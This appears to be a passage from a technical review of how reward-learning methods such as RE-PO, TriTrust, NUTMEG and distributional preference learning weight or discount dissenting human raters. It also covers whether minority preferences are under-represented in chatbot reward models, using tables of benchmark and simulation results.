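If the developer had asked only the majority, the last row would be 100%. With equal weights, the minority's objections lower it to 36%. Reweighting undoes more than a quarter of that reduction. Most of this reversal happens in the first round. Later rounds add to it because the inferred reward is now closer to the majority's, which makes the dissenters look even less reliable.

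### The two steps of RE-PO

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Crowd-BT formula to chatbots. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit, and it is higher for answers that training has made more likely than they were under the original model.

RE-PO assumes that every pair has one noise-free preference, which a rater's label either matches or reverses. Let p be the probability, under the current chatbot, that the rater's choice matches the noise-free preference. Expectation-maximisation, the standard technique for fitting models with hidden quantities, alternates between two steps.

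- In the expectation step, the probability that the label is correct becomes w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
- In the maximisation step, the chatbot trains on each label as w of a vote for the chosen answer and 1 − w of a vote for the rejected one. Each rater's new η is the average w of that rater's labels.

Suppose the current reward puts the rejected answer ahead by 1, so that p is 27%. If the rater has η = 0.9, then w = 0.77 and most of the vote goes to the answer the rater chose. If the rater has η = 0.7, then w = 0.46 and most of it goes to the answer the rater rejected. That low w also enters the average that sets the rater's next η. (In practice, Cao and colleagues update η gradually from small batches of labels.)

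The estimate of η for each rater provably converges to the rater's true reliability, meaning the share of their labels that match the noise-free preference. This requires that the model already matches the noise-free preferences and doesn't give both options equal probability on every pair. If the noise-free preference is the majority's, and the model gives it a probability near 1 on every pair, the estimate for a careful rater who disagrees with the majority on 30% of pairs converges to 0.7. That value correctly measures how often the rater agrees with the majority, but not how carefully they label.

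Many of the labels that RE-PO discounts look like errors. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number that classifies a text about a film. The preferred answer gave the right number and then rambled through unrelated problems, while the rejected one gave the number and a short explanation. Few people would defend this label as a matter of taste, and RE-PO put the probability that it was correct at 3.7%.

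### Negative trust

A rater who disagrees with the shared reward more than half the time gets a negative β in the rater-scaled formula, if the method allows one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, where their method, TriTrust, learns a trust value for each rater that can be positive, near zero or negative. When a rater's trust is negative, their choice of A over B counts as evidence for B.

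A rater with negative trust makes the same choices as an ordinary rater with the opposite reward, so the choices are not enough to determine which side is right. TriTrust resolves this by starting with equal trust for every rater and a reward of zero for everything, so the first update favors whichever side has more raters. Raters who agree with the emerging reward then gain trust, and those who oppose it lose trust until their choices are counted in reverse.

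Hosseini and colleagues call this requirement a reliable majority. Raters who share the intended reward must outnumber those who systematically oppose it. They tested the requirement 200 times for each mixture of four raters, using simulated choices with a known reward. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Raters | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts large and random |
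|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

An experiment with ten raters covered all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial raters. The method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, but learned the reversed reward when adversarial raters were in the majority.

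When the condition holds, the gains are large. On a simulated robot task with three reliable raters and one adversary, a robot trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time. The success rate was 100% for a robot trained on the true reward and near zero for one trained with all raters weighted equally. An adversary can be more useful than a rater who guesses. With two reliable raters, two random ones and one adversary, a walking robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons. With a third random rater in place of the adversary, it scored 263.

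In the simulations with three reliable raters and one adversary, average trust was about 0.84 for the reliable raters and −0.84 for the adversary. An honest rater who wanted the opposite of what the other three wanted would make the same choices as the adversary. The method would therefore give this rater the same −0.84 and count every objection as evidence for the reward the rater objects to. The rater would do better to stay silent, because silence would add no evidence for the majority's preferred reward.

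Hosseini and colleagues address this in their broader impact statement. They write that negative trust is appropriate only when raters share an underlying objective, and that when values legitimately differ, "inverting a dissenting source could override valid preferences". Their experiments include no honest dissenters, and their method has no test to distinguish an honest dissenter from an adversary.

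Few groups oppose the majority on everything, so these methods are more likely to discount a minority's choices than to invert them. In one set of simulations, the fourth rater reversed the shared preference only a quarter or half of the time and ended with trust near zero or slightly above it. TriTrust also discounts low-trust raters more heavily than the plain formula, because it multiplies each choice's effect on the reward by trust a second time. If it fitted the same ratio of 3.5 between the careless and careful raters above, the careless one would have about 12 times as much influence on a pair with a small gap.

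The choice of questions can push a partial dissenter's fitted β below zero. The careful rater disagrees on 30% of all pairs. If the developer samples each agreed pair a third as often as each disputed one, perhaps to avoid paying for obvious answers, the rater disagrees on 56% of the sampled pairs. The fitted β falls from 0.85 to −0.25, although the rater's values and care haven't changed. Methods that select the questions with the most uncertain answers could have this effect even if no one intends it.

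### The gains when raters share a truth

The case for these methods is strong when there is one right answer and raters differ in how accurately they judge it. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if raters share one set of true scores but differ in reliability, modelling those differences gives strictly more precise estimates than assuming equal reliability. Suppose two raters have β values of 2.94 and 0.85 and differ only in how careless they are. For a small reward gap, equal weighting needs about 31% more choices than the best weighting to reach the same precision.

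Xie and colleagues explicitly distinguish the tasks they address from satisfying individual preferences. In one of their examples, couriers judge how hard a delivery route is. The effort is a physical fact, even if measuring it for everyone would be impractical, so Xie and colleagues attribute the couriers' disagreements to differences in expertise.

*Relatively Rational* (2024) also explicitly assumes that raters share the same utilities. Under that assumption, its method identifies the ratio between raters' β values from their choices, without calibration data. For example, if one rater's log-odds of picking A over B are 3 and another's are 1, the first rater's β is three times the second's, whatever the utility gap between the options. Artificial agents that chose actions using the learned utilities got better results than those using utilities learned by assuming equal rationality.

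The same ratio could also be used to check the assumption. If two raters share a reward, the ratio of their log-odds is the same on every pair. For the careless and the careful rater, it would be positive on 70% of pairs and negative on the other 30%, which no two fixed β values can produce. However, estimating each rater's log-odds would take many repeated answers.

For chatbots, the evidence comes mostly from automated benchmarks. Cao and colleagues trained two language models on comparisons based on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and AI feedback. They then used AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the chatbot's answers against reference answers. These are the win rates after an adjustment for length:

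| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The three methods in the middle are robust losses, which change how much a label can affect the fit without using the rater's identity. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. rDPO corrects for a known overall rate of flipped labels. Hölder-DPO removes the influence of labels that contradict the fit most strongly. These methods helped these models little, and two of them made Llama worse.

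RE-PO's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. The gain of 7.0 points for Mistral depends on the starting value of η and how fast η is updated. With other values of either setting, the win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%, a gain of 1.6 to 4.9 points. These training data also don't identify raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of a single rater. The result therefore supports discounting suspicious labels but provides little evidence about whether to discount particular raters.

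On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified human raters, RE-PO raised the win rate over DPO from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains were similar with a different language model as the judge.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used the same dataset. Their method, RGPO, estimates how likely each rater is to answer "A is better", "tie" or "B is better" for each possible true preference. With DPO, it raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Its largest gain in that win rate with MultiPref was from 73.1% to 80.1%, using another language model and training objective. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a few scores fell by about a point or less.

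A rater's table can represent someone who avoids taking sides or tends to pick the first answer, but not someone who likes short answers, because the short answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. That rater's choices look like errors in both directions. Huang and colleagues list "conflicting personal preferences or genuine divergence" among the sources of noise, but add that their latent true preference is a statistical summary and need not be objectively correct.

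These benchmark gains don't show what happened to a minority. A single language model judges which answer is better, so the evaluation, like the training, assumes that the same answer is better for everyone. A chatbot's score on AlpacaEval 2 could improve even if the chatbot got worse for every rater whose labels the method discounted.

At least some low reliability scores reflect too little data rather than careless work. Cao and colleagues found that most of MultiPref's 227 raters had reliabilities near 1, with a persistent tail of raters who scored much lower, whom they describe as noisy. Huang and colleagues also found a tail of low-scoring raters, and the main reason for the low scores was that these raters had labelled very few comparisons. The two methods may not have picked out the same people, and neither study checked whether low-scoring raters were consistent with themselves.

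### Filtering out disputed labels

A developer can also drop doubtful labels altogether. Huang and colleagues removed the MultiPref comparisons in which raters reported the least confidence. That raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to only 36.1%, compared with 38.3% for RGPO. Filtering by raters' own confidence is less harmful to dissenters than filtering by agreement, because it keeps the labels of dissenters who are confident.

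RGPO itself filters out many comparisons, discarding those where its best estimate of the true preference is a tie. On MultiPref, a simple vote that weights all raters equally produces ties on 12% of comparisons, while RGPO's estimates produce ties on 29%. On HelpSteer2, another dataset with several labels per pair, the share rises from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues see this as removing ambiguous samples that a simple vote would have forced into a decision.

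Each remaining comparison gets a weight that depends on how much the raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. The training label goes entirely to whichever answer RGPO estimates to be better.

A minority's choices on a disputed pair weaken the majority's influence on the chatbot or remove the pair from training, but they don't move the chatbot towards what the minority prefers. The chatbot stays closer to its original behaviour on those questions, and whether this helps the minority depends on what that behaviour was.

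The correction in rDPO instead widens the fitted gap in the majority's favour. If the developer assumes that 25% of labels are flipped, a 70% vote for A counts as 90%.

### Tests where the true reliability is known

To show directly that these methods misjudge dissenters, researchers need to know how reliable each person really is. So far they have known this only in simulations.

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) simulated people steering a robot across maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Each person had preferences about these rules and a level of expertise, which corresponds to β. In 300 simulated cases, the paper compared a method that inferred preferences and expertise together with one that estimated expertise by assuming everyone shared one set of preferences. The assumed preferences were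 always wrong for the person being assessed.

Joint inference estimated expertise more accurately than the method that assumed shared preferences, especially for people with medium or high expertise. The most expert people were at the end of the scale, so a large error could only underestimate their expertise. For people with low expertise, both methods identified that it was low but could not determine how low. Doubling the number of demonstrations from 20 to 40 improved the joint estimates but not the estimates that assumed shared preferences.

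Assuming the wrong expertise also led to worse estimates of preferences. These results come from demonstrations by one person at a time, with the true preferences among a short list of candidates. The assumed preferences were also deliberately wrong, whereas in a crowd the shared reward is roughly right for the majority and wrong mainly for dissenters.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Their data are labels for single items, such as whether a comment is offensive, instead of choices between pairs. There were 500 items with five labels each, and on divisive items the two groups had opposite true opinions. Each rater also had a personal rate of spamming, or labelling at random, and the average rate ranged from 0 to 25%.

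Standard methods estimate one true label per item. One of them, MACE, also estimates how often each rater spams. NUTMEG works like MACE but estimates a separate true label for each group, so it treats raters as spammers only for disagreeing with their own group. It requires each rater's group as input.

All the standard methods stayed accurate for the majority but became less accurate for the minority as the share of divisive items grew. With five labels per item and no spam, minority raters outnumber majority raters on only about 6% of items. If every item were divisive, a simple vote would therefore match the majority's opinion 94% of the time and the minority's 6%.

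NUTMEG recovered both groups' opinions in most cases, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. It was still less accurate for the minority, and its accuracy for them fell by an average of 4.22% as spam rose from 0 to 25%. The main reason was a lack of data, since about a third of items had no label from a minority rater. With 10% spam and 20% divisive items, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of raters. A group that made up 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item for the same accuracy.

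NUTMEG also estimated the raters' competence more accurately than MACE did. The average correlation with the true values was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues conclude that a developer who uses a standard method could mistake good raters with systematic disagreements for bad ones.

That conclusion is plausible, but the correlations don't fully establish it. They were about the same for majority and minority raters. The minority correlation would not change if MACE scored every minority rater 0.3 too low, because a constant error doesn't affect a correlation. Comparing the two groups' average competence scores would test more directly whether the method treats dissent as incompetence.

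NUTMEG estimates separate labels for each group, but it assumes that everyone in a group has the same true opinion, so it treats a sincere dissenter within the group as a spammer. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on whether the groups match the real disagreements. Ivey and colleagues tested it on real ratings, grouping raters by gender, age, race and education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on a majority vote, on MACE's labels or on the raw ratings. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues think views in those data did not vary systematically by demographic group. For example, some raters found encouraging remarks with swear words offensive and others did not.

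## Are minority groups under-represented in the reward models measured so far?

In the NUTMEG simulation, researchers could easily see when a minority's opinions got lost because they had chosen everyone's opinions themselves. With real people, researchers can only compare a trained reward model with the choices each group made. In these comparisons, reward models match the choices of some demographic groups more closely than those of others. The gaps range from about 1 to 16 percentage points and vary between models, and small samples probably account for part of them.

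A group's preferences can lose influence at four steps: the choice of raters, the combination of their labels, the rationality model and the policy training. To find which step causes a gap between groups, researchers have to change one step and hold the others fixed. They have done this for the other three steps, but apparently not for the rationality model.

### How well reward models match demographic groups

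Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, compared nine reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, with the choices of more than 1,500 people in PRISM. A group's agreement rate is the share of answer pairs that the reward model and the group's members rank in the same order. The gap for an attribute is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. These are the gaps in percentage points:

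| Attribute | Smallest gap of the nine models | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Age | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.7 | 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 11.6 | 16.1 |

Even if a model treats everyone alike, gaps of this kind grow with the number of groups and shrink as the groups get larger. If the true agreement rate is 65% for everyone, chance alone produces an average gap of about 1 point among three groups of 5,000 pairs each, and 6.6 points among ten groups of 500 pairs each. The study distinguishes three genders and ten religions, some of them probably very small groups in PRISM, so the table exaggerates the difference between the gender and religion gaps. For one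 model, a 10.1-point gap between religions was compatible with chance (p = 0.22).

Chance does not explain all the differences between groups. Differences by ethnicity were significant at the 1% level for all nine models, by religion and by location for eight, and by gender for only one. The p-values are probably too small, because each person made many comparisons and the tests treat these as independent. But some p-values are below one in a billion, and those differences would probably still be significant after a correction.

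Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gaps arise because labelling work is concentrated in a few regions. Two of the nine models share a base model but differ in their preference data. Their gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points for religion, but 2.2 and 5.1 points for marital status. The preference data therefore seem to affect the gaps, though the two datasets may differ in prompts and answers as well as raters.

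A group's agreement rate may be low even if the reward model is accurate. Suppose a model correctly predicts which answer everyone prefers, but one group picks its preferred answer 75% of the time and another only 70%. The model's agreement rates would still differ by 5 points. People with weaker English may misread answers more often, which could explain part of the gap by English proficiency. PRISM's participants also held their own conversations, so some groups may have asked about more divisive subjects.

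The same study also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group and scored the answers with a reward model. The average reward was −5.47 for white personas, −5.79 for Black ones and −6.33 for Indigenous ones. These averages are evidence of how the reward model treats GPT-4o's impression of each group, which may differ from what members of the group would say.

### Which groups come out worst?

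Reward models can fit some socially disadvantaged groups better than most other groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers that 60 groups of Americans gave to 493 survey questions. The models fitted people from the American South with little formal education best. People who earned less than $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked badly. The models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was 0.91 among income groups, only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 for US citizenship.

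To make the comparison, Elle used the Boltzmann formula to turn the rewards for each question's answers into percentages. The percentages therefore depend on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Overall agreement with PRISM's participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models, and differences in scale may explain some of that range.

The scale of the rewards can also affect which groups seem well represented. If the rewards are nearly equal, the formula gives a nearly even split between the answers. A group split 55% to 45% then looks like a good match, while a group split 90% to 10% looks like a bad match whichever answer it favours. People with extreme political views probably agree with each other more than other people do, which could explain why every reward model seems to fit them badly.

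Uneven numbers of raters create a similar artefact in tests of language models that act as judges. If five people from one group rate an item and only one person from another does, the judge is tested against a spread of scores from the first group but a single score from the second. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) repeated its comparisons with one randomly chosen rater per group and item. In base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the gaps shrank substantially and a few changed direction. The gaps also shrank in instruction-tuned models, but the racial gap kept its direction in every model.

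Results also vary between datasets. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models with people who moderate online content. On three datasets, the models were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On a fourth, the closest groups differed between models.

### Minorities that demographic comparisons miss

A reward model can have similar agreement rates across demographic groups and still do badly for people with a minority preference. Suppose 20% of people in every demographic group like short answers and everyone else likes long ones. If a reward model matches 90% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's, its agreement rate is 74% in every demographic group, so comparing those groups would not reveal how poorly it predicts the minority's choices.

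Differences in taste of this kind seem to be common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and identified possible causes, sometimes several for one pair. They judged that answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual errors or garbled output contributed in only 14% and 24%. The raters did not explain their choices in this analysis, so these causes are the researchers' interpretation.

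A more direct approach is to measure how well a reward model predicts each individual. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies measures of income inequality to the error rates of individual raters. One of these, the Gini coefficient, is zero when the model is equally accurate for everyone. It is 0.49 in the example of short and long answers, so it detects the loss without any demographic information. The models' accuracy varied between raters on generated images, views of Montreal streets and jokes. Many well-known preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, do not identify their raters, so nobody can calculate these measures for them.

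### Changing who is asked

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the raters and kept the rest of the training fixed. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then used DPO to train separate chatbots on equal numbers of ratings from each group, repeated this with seven language models, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini.

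Chatbots trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the chatbots trained on women's and men's ratings.

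The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change a chatbot, but it doesn't show that any group is under-represented when developers pool the ratings. A single language model scored every chatbot, and nobody asked Black participants whether the chatbot trained on their ratings suited them better. Differences in how raters used the scale could also produce these effects. Agreement within each group was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a group's average describes many of its members poorly.

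Developers can also choose between non-demographic pools of annotators, such as crowdworkers and experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, where two people from each pool judged every pair of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the two people within each pool agreed, the pools chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A comparison of another benchmark's authors with recruited experts gave a similar figure, 8.5%.

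Some of these reversals would happen even if both pools had the same preferences. If everyone in both pools preferred the same answer and picked it 80% of the time, the pools would still choose opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous. The reversal rate therefore does not show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. The language models' win rates are better evidence. Switching pools changed them by up to 2.8 percentage points, while chance alone would typically change them by about one point, given roughly 3,500 comparisons per model.

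These shifts did not change the ranking of the six language models in either benchmark. Disagreements about individual answers can largely cancel out when developers only compare chatbots' average performance. Jha warns against relying on this, because the same shifts would have a 28% chance of changing the order of at least one pair of models in a ranking of six, an 86% chance in a ranking of ten and an almost 100% chance in a ranking of twenty. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so the disagreements may still affect them, but the study did not train any.

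It did test three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. Automated benchmarks can therefore favour one pool of raters too, including the benchmarks researchers use to show that a method for discounting unreliable raters works.

### Changing how labels are combined

Ali and colleagues also combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways before training:

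| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

A majority vote did little better than a single rating, and the average did almost as well as keeping every rating. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 4, the majority vote is 1 and the dissenter has no effect, while the average is 2. Unanimous ratings did poorly, but that may just reflect a lack of data, because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers.

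This experiment isolates the effect of how labels are combined on the chatbots' behaviour. However, it again measures toxicity as judged by one language model. Keeping the dissenting ratings made the chatbots less toxic, but dissenters who thought the majority was too strict might have liked the result less.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of a Boltzmann reward model, one on the majority's choice for each pair and one on every rater's choice, and tested both on 500 new pairs. Training on the majority's choices made the model more confident. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority, that version gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the version trained on every rater's choice.

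Neither version clearly separated contested pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues report similar, though not identical, gaps on both kinds of pair, even after training on every label. Another reward model, which predicts helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, gave average gaps of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on the most strongly contested ones. Training with such a model rewards a chatbot almost as much for taking the favoured side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everybody prefers.

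The models are also overconfident on pairs that most raters called a tie. The Boltzmann model trained on majority labels gave its favoured answer 66%, and Skywork, a much larger commercial-grade model, gave 76%. These figures are always for the answer the model favours, so any random error in the estimated reward gap pushes them above 50%. If the true gap is zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average is 67%. The models may therefore be failing to predict how people will judge new pairs, whether or not a minority is involved.

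Two further studies of label combination did not train a reward model. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on about half the posts. The researchers trained one classifier on the majority label, one on the proportion of raters who chose each label, and one with a separate output for each rater.

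| Training labels | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about "hateful" or "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate output for each rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of these methods recovers what a majority vote discards. The accuracy figures only weakly support this, because accuracy here means matching a single label for each post. If two raters choose "hateful" and one chooses "offensive", a classifier that learned those proportions perfectly would still choose "hateful", the same label as a majority vote. Only its confidence would differ, and confidence did improve. The researchers also averaged the separate outputs before testing, which merged the raters again.

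They have stronger evidence that the disagreement is genuine. Raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. Those who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive mostly highlighted the same words as each other, just as raters who agreed did. They seem to have read the posts the same way but had different thresholds for calling one hateful. The dataset has no demographic information, so it can't show whether those thresholds differed between groups.

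*Hidden Consensus* examines what happens when developers keep only the most popular answer. Twenty Malaysians judged whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people rating each prompt. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so keeping only one discarded another that most raters accepted. The paper illustrates this with the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

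Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, so the 79% figure is not by itself evidence that the discarded answers belong to different cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some discarded answers had coherent local or practical justifications.

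A reward model can preserve these answers, because two equally acceptable answers can have equal rewards. They are lost when someone keeps only the winning answer, either before fitting the reward or when training the chatbot to give the answer with the highest reward.

### Preference collapse with a correct reward

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when policy training almost eliminates a minority's answer. They assume that the reward represents everyone's choices perfectly, so the collapse cannot come from the raters, the labels or the rationality model.

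If the usual penalty for moving away from the original model has strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the original model) × e^(reward/λ).

For two answers, the chatbot's odds of giving A are therefore the original model's odds multiplied by people's odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/λ. If 60% of people prefer A, people's odds are 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot gives A this often:

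| Original model gives A | Chatbot gives A, λ = 1 | Chatbot gives A, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

The chatbot matches people's preferences only if the penalty weight λ is 1 and the original model favours neither answer. A weak penalty amplifies the majority's preference, while a strong one preserves whichever answer the original model favoured, even if most people prefer the other. Whether a group is under-represented therefore depends on the original model as well as the group's size.

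Real language models strongly favor some answers over others. Xiao and colleagues had Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B each write pairs of answers to the same prompts. Each model usually gave one answer in its pair almost all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. Length may be one reason, because each additional word lowers the probability of an answer.

They then kept the reward and replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. The divergence between the chatbot's preferences and the reward's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. This isolates policy training as a cause of the mismatch. However, the experiment measured only how well the chatbot matched the reward and did not identify any groups of raters.

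The training algorithm can also matter more than the choice of raters. Ali and colleagues trained chatbots on the same toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings with DPO and with GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces answers scoring above the average of several attempts. Toxicity fell by 0.159 with DPO and 0.020 with GRPO. This difference is about four times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

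### No test of the rationality model alone

No published experiment seems to have used real raters' choices to measure how changing only the rationality model affects the result for each group. Among the closest experiments, Horter and colleagues changed β for individual comparisons and kept the labels fixed, but they created the labels themselves and measured cognitive bias. Ghosal and colleagues compared a default β, a fitted β and an exact model of each bias, but their biased people were simulated and did not belong to groups with different values. The RE-PO and RGPO experiments used real, identified raters, but a language model judged the results without considering whose preferences they matched.

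The group gaps in existing reward models could therefore come from any of the four steps, so they don't show whether the Boltzmann model contributes. MultiPref provides weak evidence that the Boltzmann model's assumption about errors may be wrong. If errors become rarer as the reward gap grows, people should agree more when comparing answers from a strong and a weak language model than from two similar ones. Jha found no such trend. The majorities of the two pools differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the most unequal ones. But the better model does not always give the better answer, and the figures depend on a rule for breaking ties within each pool.

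PRISM has most of the data a direct test would need, because it links each person's choices to their demographic group. Researchers could fit the same network to the same choices twice, once with the plain Boltzmann model and once with a flip rate, and compare how well each version predicts new choices by each group. Suppose a group has 2,000 test comparisons and the two versions rank the answers differently on 5% of them. If neither version were better for the group, the difference in agreement would have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so the test could detect an effect of about one point. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, because even two fits of the same rationality model can differ by chance.

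## Which methods keep minority preferences, and what do they need?

Reward inference with a better rationality model would still produce one reward for everyone. Methods that keep a minority's preferences instead produce outputs such as a distribution of rewards, a mix of answers or a separate reward for each person. These methods differ mainly in the information they need about the raters.

| Method | What it must know | What it produces | Rationality model |
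|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Nothing | A spread of rewards for each answer | Errors and disagreement both widen the spread |
| Population-proportional alignment | Nothing | Answers roughly in proportion to their supporters | No errors |
| Variational preference learning | Several choices from each rater | A reward for each rater | Boltzmann, β = 1 for all |
| Low-rank personal rewards | Several choices from each rater | A reward for each rater | Boltzmann, β = 1 for all |
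| Max-min training | Several choices from each rater, or each rater's group | One chatbot, trained for the worst-off group | Boltzmann, β = 1 for all |
| Groupwise learning | The groups of each rater and each user | A mix of answers for each combination of groups | Boltzmann, one β for all |

### A spread of rewards for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for pooled data, works with anonymous choices. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer's reward. The probability that a rater picks A over B is then

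Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

which is the Thurstone model with a separate spread for each answer. Another version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values, so the distribution can have two peaks. Both versions are trained by maximum likelihood.

The spread covers everything that influences raters but is hidden from the reward model, including who they are, which instructions they followed and how careless they were. A wide spread can therefore mean that two groups disagree or that everyone finds the answer hard to judge.

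The researchers measure these hidden influences across a dataset with r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between answers. On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The lower value for the combined data showed that it mixed two standards, although the training data didn't mark which standard each label followed.

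A cautious developer can score each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of the mean. On the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, this reduced how often the harmful reply scored higher from 25% to 20% with the mean-and-variance version and to 13% with the other version. Scoring by the mean raised it to 31% and 32% respectively, so the improvement came from using the bottom 1%.

This kind of caution gives every group something like a veto, which can also hurt a minority. In the Pell Grant example, including the information raises average utility by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across users. A normal distribution with those values has its 1st percentile at −0.83, so the cautious score rules out the information, even though nobody loses more than 0.1 from seeing it.

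### Answers in proportion to their supporters

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, also use anonymous choices, but they aim for a chatbot that gives each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairwise choices don't show how many people that is, but they do set an upper limit. If only 30% of raters prefer A to some other answer, at most 30% can have A as their favourite. The algorithm has two steps:

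1. For each answer, find u, the smallest share of choices it gets against any other answer.
2. Give each answer with probability u divided by the sum of all the u values.

When raters split 70% to 30% between two answers, the chatbot gives the majority's answer 70% of the time and the minority's 30%. In the earlier example with four answers, 51% of raters ranked them A, C, D, B and 49% ranked them B, C, D, A. The u values are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B, 0.49 for C and 0 for D, so the chatbot gives A 34% of the time and B and C 33% each. It gives C that often even though no rater ranked C first, because the pairwise shares would be the same if 49% of raters ranked C first and nobody ranked B first.

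Kim and colleagues prove that each answer gets at least its supporters' share divided by the sum of the u values, which here is 67% of that share. They also prove that no method can always both answer proportionally and choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote.

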